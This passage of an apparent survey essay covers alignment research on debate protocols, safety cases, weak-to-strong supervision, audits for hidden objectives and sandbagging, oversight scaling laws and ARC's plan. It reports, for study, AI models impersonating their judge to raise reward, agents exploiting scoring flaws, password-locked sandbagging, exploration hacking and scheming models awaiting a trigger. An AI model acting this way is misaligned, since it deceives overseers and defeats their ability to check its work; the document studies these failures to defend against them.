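In October the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a new protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not discuss the error, but it uses the corrected definition. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, and now she also states which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of her argument.

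Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the published papers in a field support her conclusion, when in fact most do not. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one at random from those she calls supportive, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a lie about a single paper would be enough to reverse the result, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

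The debate continues in the same way on the chosen subclaim. With s equal to 4 and five levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer in each debate. Running about 3,100 debates raises the chance of catching it at least once to 95 per cent. If every claim has 99 subclaims, a judge who checked everything would face about 9.5 billion questions.

This protocol improves on the 2025 one in two ways that matter for training. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, rather than on average over a distribution of questions. Following the rules honestly is also best for each player whatever the other does, whereas Bob's best strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect the second change to make training more stable.

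They also proved that, under the same assumptions, any procedure that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs roughly as many questions as theirs. For an argument that needs all of its 10,000 steps, their formula implies that a procedure with at least a 90 per cent chance of being right must check at least 8,000 of them. The bound holds even if the procedure can read the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob, although Bob's questions about human judgement count towards the total. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that they saw no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. There is now a proof that, in this setting, no general method can do so without asking many questions about human judgement.

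Getting around the bound would require some knowledge of how human judgement works. Similar results in complexity theory rely on using the computation's internal structure. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they don't rule out relaxing the assumption in some other way.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the second debater is necessary. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they design protocols in which a single AI system has to convince a checker. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no such protocol can cover every computation that relies on human judgement, because the result may depend on every human answer. One group of the protocols works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. If that share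 is 1 per cent, the most efficient version needs on the order of a hundred human judgements, however long the computation is.

So both the debate protocols and this alternative work when no small set of errors can reverse the conclusion. Whether the arguments that matter in practice meet this condition is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that conclusions drawn from many noisy experiments may meet it, that mathematical proofs do not, and that developers could have a computer check the proofs instead.

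### From debate to a safe deployment

A theorem about debate concerns the best strategies in a game. A developer needs further steps to conclude that a particular AI system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues set out these steps in their 2025 safety case sketch, which they wrote with prover-estimator debate in mind, a month before the first version of its theorem appeared.

In the chosen deployment, a few mistakes should do little harm. One copy of the system answers developers' questions about AI research but can't run code. Another is the research agent in the sealed datacentre, which developers reset after each run. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the agent's paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

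The safety case rests on four key claims:

1. Training has brought the models close to the equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because developers keep training the system on its new work.
4. A system that makes so few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

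Each claim needs its own support. For the second, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each. Debate is meant to give the same answers with a small fraction of the work. This leaves open whether the full procedure would give true answers.

| Link | Support | Standing in late 2026 |
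|---|---|---|
| Capable enough debaters exist | Soundness and completeness theorem | Proved, but the construction can't be run |
| Training can find them | Results about much simpler games | Argued weakly |
| Exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop it | None; Buhl and colleagues call it mostly a hunch | Hoped for |
| The models do not hack exploration | No reliable method yet | Hoped for |
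| Debate gives the same answers as the full procedure | Debate theorems | Proved for stable arguments |
| Arguments in AI research are stable | None | Hoped for |
| Human judges have no serious systematic errors | Trial debates, still to be run | Hoped for |
| Continued training keeps mistakes rare | Christiano's low-stakes argument | Argued |
| Sabotage takes more mistakes than the system makes | Analysis of possible attacks, still to be done | Argued |

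The judges are a larger problem than the table may suggest. Random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit an error that people make consistently. Developers can check judges against known answers in mathematics, but the judges may have different weaknesses where nobody knows the answers. The model that simulates human judges could also misrepresent them on purpose. A debater could also define the same word differently in two subclaims. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

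For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the system places its mistakes where they do the most harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of ten (1 per cent) are bad, and sabotage requires many more than ten. The same average is compatible with 99 clean runs and one in which every action is bad. The 2025 theorem concerns averages over questions, so it doesn't exclude this pattern. The protocol of Li and colleagues would help because it makes honesty the best strategy on every question, but only if training produces a system that follows the best strategy.

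Even if all four claims are granted, the mistakes add up. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a term to Christiano's bound on the total shortfall, equal to the error rate times the number of decisions times the most harm one decision can do. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a million decisions, each able to do at most one unit of harm, this term is 10,000. As the number of decisions grows, Christiano's bound shrinks as a fraction of that number, but the added term stays at 1 per cent.

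### Exploration hacking

Buhl and colleagues regard the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap. Suppose Bob knows a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about. If he never uses it, training can't reinforce it. His scores stop improving, as they would if he had reached the equilibrium, so developers who look only at the scores can't tell the difference.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas for getting one. Developers could freeze Alice, continue training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls. If it hardly does, this is some evidence that she was already playing about as well as she could, but the result would be the same if Bob were holding back. Developers could also take many samples from a model they trust and use the best sample's reward as a minimum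 for what the untrusted model ought to achieve. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods that look inside the model.

They prefer this problem to detecting scheming because forgone reward is easier to define than a hidden intention. That advantage depends on the second claim. If the judges reward persuasive falsehoods, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more of them. Solving exploration would therefore help little without reliable human judgement, and a developer can't treat the two as separate problems.

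The sketch also doesn't cover situations where a few mistakes could be disastrous, since the third and fourth claims fail there. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting the system generate many candidate actions and applying something like the training process to them before it carries any out, but they have little confidence in this so far. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which doesn't cover everything people want from a research agent. A paper can contain only true statements and still use a poor experiment or a misleading framing. Some such errors would look harmless individually but do damage together, and Buhl and colleagues think catching them may take methods other than debate.

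## Testing a reduction by experiment

Several links in the argument for debate have no proof, and some, such as the link from a judge's verdict to the truth, probably never will. Researchers can still test such links by supplying a solution to the subproblem artificially, as a theorist supplies an oracle, and checking whether a solution to the target problem follows.

Suppose someone claims that removing a dangerous behaviour from a model reduces to finding it. To test this, an experimenter can plant a behaviour, tell another team exactly what it is, and let them retrain the model to remove it. If the behaviour still appears in new situations, finding it was not enough, and the claim is false for this model. If it disappears, the claim has held in one case. The experiment does not test whether the team could have found the behaviour without help, or whether retraining would work on a more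 capable model.

The experimenter also needs an independent way to score the target, so most of these experiments use mathematics, code or exam questions with known answers in place of open questions.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an early design that became known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts only grade the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version with question-answering tasks. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than they did unaided and substantially better than the assistant alone, so their oversight added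 something.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a weaker model, which makes the experiment quick to repeat. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and this copy the student recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60 per cent and the copy scores 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap.

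The conditional here is that if a supervisor's labels are roughly right, a stronger model trained on them will do the task as well as it can. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model of about GPT-2's ability recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and the best it could do itself. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also encouraged it to make confident predictions of its own. GPT-4 therefore did better than its supervisor but not as well as it could, so the full conditional did not hold. Recovery was particularly poor on reward modelling, which means predicting how people will rate a chatbot's answers.

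A student that copied its supervisor's errors would have recovered none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why superhuman models may come closer to copying errors than GPT-4 did. Superhuman models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, so human errors may be easy for them to imitate, whereas GPT-4 may have known little about the errors of a small model. GPT-4 had also seen people do these tasks in its training text, but training text may not include examples of superhuman performance.

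Later work has mostly narrowed the result. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) proves, for a family of training losses, that a strong model that overfits to unlimited weak labels falls back to the weak model's level. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that none of the three strategies it analyses, including brief training on weak labels, meets its criteria for success. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) covers related methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy examples. It finds that these methods do worse when a prominent feature of the data is unrelated to truth, and that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used idealised data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days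 tuning four earlier methods to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap.

### Debates in front of weaker judges

A weak supervisor may do better with help from a debate. Buhl and colleagues left trial debates with human judges for others to run. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another copy argued for a false one. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

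Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single advocate argued for one of the two statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). This is good evidence that an opponent helps, but after the debate the judges still chose the wrong one of two answers about 42 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to other questions on the same topic, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

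Language models had mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, though this drop was just short of statistically significant. These results matter for debate as a training method because developers would probably use models in place of human judges most of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three pairings, and no differently in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling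 right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Developers could measure both before relying on debate. With only five pairings, though, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

None of these debaters had any training in the game, and training rewards a debater for learning the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model that had no answer key. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this 30 per cent of the way through training, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

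When a critic earned a reward for every solution the judge rejected, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without the critic and training on the answer key. The result would have been negative if the judge's verdicts had become inaccurate as quickly with a critic as without one.

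Training with the answer key provides a large part of outer alignment, since it rewards exactly the right final answers. But the model still earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was larger than with a judge. Kenton and colleagues don't yet know why. The finding counts against any claim that a correct objective is enough, because the model still has to generalise from it.

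They also gave the critic a reason to be truthful by using the answer key to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they rewarded it for that alone, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Being able to recognize correct solutions was therefore not enough, at least with this judge.

The main result also depends on a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues think players will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. In similar experiments on easier problems, Wells and others (2026) saw accuracy rise, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both groups could detect this because mathematics problems have known answers.

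### Oversight across a widening gap

These experiments each test a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. They played many models against one another in four games. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 1 game in 11.

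Oversight can also be done in a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For example, suppose the trusted model and the strong model are 400 points apart in general ability, each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game, and the strong model is as good at escaping as the trusted model is at catching it. Overseeing the strong model directly then works 50 per cent of the time. With a model halfway between them, each step works 76 per cent of the time and both steps work 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, each works 85 per cent of the time, but all four work only 52 per cent of the time.

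| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

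Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated how often a whole chain would fail by assuming the steps were independent. If a real chain failed more often than they calculated, that would count against the method. The models deceived only because they were prompted to, and models that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

### Planted behaviours

Hidden objectives are hard to study because nobody knows when a search has missed one, so researchers deliberately train them into models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four teams of auditors found an objective that the experimenters had trained a model to conceal. Four teams are a small sample, and auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

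*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle bias in favour of one country's interests, in 56 versions of an open model. Half the versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

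The agent named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity helped on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on those with the stronger concealment training. This is evidence against the claim that finding hidden behaviour reduces to access to a model's internals.

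The agent also missed behaviours even when a tool gave it the right evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Auditing doesn't reduce to producing evidence, because someone still has to form the right hypothesis.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got a clearer null result. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt included a password. Models could also have harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours of work on them and classified only one correctly, missing a sandbagger and calling all three harmless models sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team classified two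 correctly.

Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging.

The main objection to these studies is that a planted problem may differ from one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw might be spread more widely and harder to find. Planting can also make a problem harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had no need to reason about hiding, so auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. But they warn that a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of its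 own goals.

One reply is to plant the problem in several ways and see how much the result changes. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors should test their tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. This prevents overconfidence in a tool that works on only one kind, but natural flaws may still differ from all the planted ones.

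Another reply is to wait for the problem to appear without planting it. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate the judge without being taught to, because doing so raised its reward. They also planted misalignment by instructing the model to give wrong answers, but ordinary training soon overrode the instruction, and they call this a mild test. The unplanned behaviour is better evidence about training, but the researchers could measure the damage only because they had an answer key.

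### Automating alignment research

Perhaps the most ambitious claim is that alignment reduces to automating alignment research, because AI systems that could do the research well enough would solve whatever problems remain. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving ways to evaluate AI, including scalable oversight.

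Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this. They asked Claude agents to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and seeing their scores. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method earned nothing if it failed to improve even one of them. Methods that damaged general ability were disqualified.

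The agents reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. If the gains had disappeared there, the agents would only have learned to pass the tests. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

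The claim is that if several sound benchmarks measure a failure, agents can find a training method that reduces it. This depends mostly on whether the failure can be measured soundly. If the benchmarks for deception counted confident lies as honest answers, the agents would find methods that produce confident lies, and the scores would rise just as smoothly. Chen and colleagues found that gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so even for familiar failures the agents depended on people having chosen good measures.

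Wen and colleagues set Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, and in five days the agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap on a task where people had recovered 23 per cent. But the agents also exploited flaws in the measure. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels that the method was supposed to do without. On programming tasks, they wrote tests and ran the code, bypassing both the weak supervisor and the strong student. The researchers had predicted none of this. When they applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, the model's score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

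For failures that nobody can measure, automated research would need scalable oversight, which is one of the problems the agents were meant to solve. The claim is then circular unless practice on measurable problems is enough to make progress on the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this approach can fail even if no agent sabotages the work and a solution exists, because agents and people may share the same blind spots.

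Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a laboratory would do. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on that data scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the audit score, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

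## Why informal claims rarely get checked

An experiment can test a reduction claim only if the claim specifies what to build and what to measure. Most reduction claims in alignment don't, and few people examine them closely. One exception is the claim behind the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One of ARC's researchers has published a frank account of the progress on each part of its plan, and a former ARC researcher has published a long critique.

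### ARC's plan

ARC hopes to reduce much of alignment to explaining neural networks. Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by running it, which tells them little about rare situations. ARC wants an algorithm that uses an explanation of a model's internal structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. People would not need to follow the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025).

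Suppose a catastrophe detector flags an output only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Developers can work this out by measuring each condition separately, which takes about 3 million runs. Waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10^18 runs.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned that year as executive director, describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so developers could explain a network for roughly the cost of training it. He thinks the second bet is less likely than not to hold. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most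 ambitious goals in time, and recommends the plan as a backup in case existing methods break down.

The reduction claim is that winning both bets would greatly lower the risk of AI escaping human control. Christiano argues briefly that someone who understands why a model's answers are good in training could predict when they will stop being good, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He grants that this does not obviously solve the core of the problem, but writes that after long thought "I feel confident in this conviction". The 10 per cent therefore mostly reflects his doubt about the bets. He has much less doubt that winning them would greatly lower the risk, and nobody can yet test that step directly.

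Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the plan in more detail in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself. During training, a monitoring program would detect structure as it appears in the network. Another program would turn this structure into advice for an estimator, which would calculate the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model until that probability was acceptably small. Winer lists five ingredients for this plan.

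| Ingredient | Winer's assessment |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights, not from samples of its behaviour | Often beat sampling on networks with random weights |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | ARC has no nontrivial example that it fully understands |
| A way to handle real data, such as what people type into a chatbot | Little concrete work, but the problem is now a series of bounded technical questions |
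| A mathematical definition of what to reward | The most neglected part, with no tests possible for years |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags good results that came about in the wrong way (optional) | Nobody has a precise conjecture, let alone serious evidence |

ARC's plan requires "mechanistic" estimators, but ARC has not defined this central term. Winer explains that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 520 of the 1,000 we check do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that half of all numbers qualify and that one number's answer is no guide to another's. The 520 then affect the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers we checked, so the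 result is 50.000002 per cent. If the starting presumption is wrong, the estimate may be badly wrong too. ARC expects that such cases always have some further structure to find, and that adding it as advice corrects the error.

Stated explicitly, the plan is that if ARC can build the estimators, find the structure and describe real inputs, and if somebody supplies a function that scores outcomes correctly, then training against the estimates produces a safe model. Finding that function is a large part of outer alignment, so it belongs to the remainder. The plan also has the bridging assumption that developers can let ARC observe a network's entire training. ARC wants this access because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what one learns by running it, so studying only the finished network might be hopeless. A laboratory that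 only retrains a base model it built years earlier could not offer this access.

### A former researcher's audit

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's plan. He repeatedly failed to present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of it, so he waited to understand them better, but never did. He left very sceptical of the plan and wrote three critical posts with ARC's support. ARC announced the posts on its website and recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

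Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) starts from the diamond-and-camera scenario that ARC used in its work on eliciting latent knowledge. On a carefully chosen set of examples, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the picture is the same but has a different explanation. ARC wanted an algorithm that detects this change.

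ARC's researchers often simplified the problem by assuming that they already had a slow, trustworthy model, and that developers had trained a faster model to give the same answers. The algorithm then only has to detect when the fast model departs from the slow one, without running the slow one. This gives "anomaly" a clear meaning, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes the problem easier. Suppose the slow model plays chess by working through every possible continuation, and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move. To explain this, and to detect when the network plays badly on purpose, ARC would have to match activity in the network with parts of the exhaustive search, and Matolcsi can't imagine how. He expects similar trouble when the slow model reasons at length in words and the fast one answers immediately.

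The chess example is extreme, but it is a fair objection to a method meant to work in the worst case. It also matters for ARC's priorities, because Matolcsi thinks most of ARC's theoretical work at the time assumed a slow, reliable detector. If he is right, that assumption clarified the question but did not help answer it.

Without a trusted model for comparison, the algorithm needs another way to separate harmful anomalies from harmless ones. Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The AI has never seen this before, but it builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The camera shows the diamond for an unusual reason, although nothing is wrong. Everyone at ARC agreed that such cases would probably cause false alarms. Matolcsi feared alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish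 cases. He wasn't sure they really disagreed, since nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

ARC's proposed repair relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may make the diamond disappear, but the cameras will still agree. Deleting half the actions of an AI that tampers with cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi liked the idea but found a counterexample. If a thief tries to tamper with the cameras and an honest AI defends all of them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended. The cameras then disagree, and the honest AI appears to have tampered with them. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

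He also doubts that the method would catch a scheming model, one that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power. Such a model behaves well and later betrays people for the same reason, to gain power, so an algorithm that looks for unusual reasons might find none.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi discusses how to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, which can't be fully determined by analyzing the model.

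A scheming model could also wait for a signal that developers can't include in any test. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Any distribution of test inputs gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehavior would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged that it would need a more sophisticated method to handle such cases.

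### ARC's replies

In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. The researcher was hoping for an intermediate goal, a formal framework for explanations that works on neural networks and would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this requires a way to handle what ARC called empirical regularities, the facts a model picks up from data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After discussing this with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem.

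Christiano replied in 2026, after his return, that the plan had become bolder and easier to falsify. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that need no explanation. Matolcsi had asked what would stop someone from treating "the model behaves nicely when asked" the same way, which would hide what ARC wants to find. Christiano agreed that this had been a frightening problem. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to treat only facts about real data as given. For example, an estimator should be able to estimate how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than one could by playing out a set of games.

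He also dropped a requirement that Matolcsi had called crucial and extremely hard, a rule for deciding which of a network's many features are worth explaining. ARC had imagined a separate argument for each question about a network. It now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it. The estimator would handle unimportant details, and it can spend more computing time on them.

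Christiano concedes that these changes make the plan more ambitious overall, because they move difficulty into its early steps. That makes the claim easier to test. If ARC can't explain networks that do purely computational tasks, it can no longer blame the failure on empirical regularities. He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

By the time Winer wrote, ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside, and he listed it as optional. Matolcsi's argument about false alarms therefore went unanswered, but ARC's plan no longer depends on answering it.

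### Why checking this claim was hard

ARC supported its critic, published his criticism and changed its plan in ways that address part of it. Even under these good conditions, the claim was very hard to check.

To check the claim, Matolcsi had to learn it from the people who held it, and fifteen months beside them were not enough. ARC usually answered several of his objections by saying that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model has, or as the training process has. In his third post he starts to explain what this means, then breaks off and admits that he was "just regurgitating half-remembered words". Christiano and Xu may have had a clear idea that he failed to grasp, or the idea may have been unclear, and an outsider couldn't tell which. By contrast, the researchers who broke the encryption method OCB2 needed only its published security proof.

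The people who check informal reduction claims tend to be insiders. For example, *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which partly retracts earlier criticism of ARC, is by someone who had spent about three months there. Insiders know the most, but they are few and usually chose the work because they found it promising.

The conditional also changed while Matolcsi was examining it. Researchers should repair a claim when a critic finds a hole, as cryptographers often do, but a cryptographer's repair has a new text that anyone can compare with the old one. When Christiano set out the new version of ARC's plan, Matolcsi replied that he was no longer in the loop enough to engage constructively. The person best placed to judge whether the changes met his objections therefore could not do so, and someone else would have to start again.

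There were also very few experiments to run. Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and another laying the road in New York by planning how to use explanations nobody had yet produced. In the clearest experiment on rare events, a simple method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, an older technique that deliberately tries inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. This is weak evidence against ARC's plan, since it was a first experiment with a crude method, but it gave both sides a result to discuss.

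Researchers could probably test whether explanations are enough for safety before they learn to find explanations. They could build a small network that fails only when three rare features occur together, write the explanation by hand, give it to an estimator and train the network against the estimate. If the network still failed after training, explanations would not be enough even in an easy case. If it stopped failing, explanations would have been enough in one case, where the structure was simple enough for a person to describe.

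Finally, refuting an informal claim takes a lot of time and brings little reward. ARC's 2022 contest paid entrants for proposals, while ARC's own researchers wrote the counterexamples. Breaking a widely used encryption method makes a cryptographer's reputation, but there is less recognition in refuting a plan that its own director gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Resentment of criticism doesn't seem to be the problem. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* reports that ARC received criticism "amazingly well", and that its author kept getting work in the field despite often attacking other people's theories.

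High stakes further weaken the effect of a refutation. Christiano estimates that ARC's work might cut the risk of takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent, and he thinks few other projects can compete with that. A critic who convinced him that the benefit was half as large might not change what he does. Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero, and wrote that, given the stakes, he would have stayed if he had thought the chance was any higher. Working on long shots can be reasonable, but the low odds here are the odds of ARC solving the subproblem. Christiano is confident that solving it would solve the larger problem, so the low odds don't justify leaving that claim unexamined.

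### Judging without a test

When nobody can run an experiment, people have to judge a research plan by reading it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced safety researchers agree when they do this. A language model wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety projects, mostly using questions from real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

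Before discussion, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only for choices that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of all choices.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. The other models scored as low as about 41 per cent, and none did clearly better than chance.

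These figures measure agreement, not correctness, because nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. The sample of ten researchers from two organisations is also small and may not represent the field. But the proposals described concrete experiments that one or two people could finish in a few months. Reduction claims are more abstract, so researchers probably agree about them even less.

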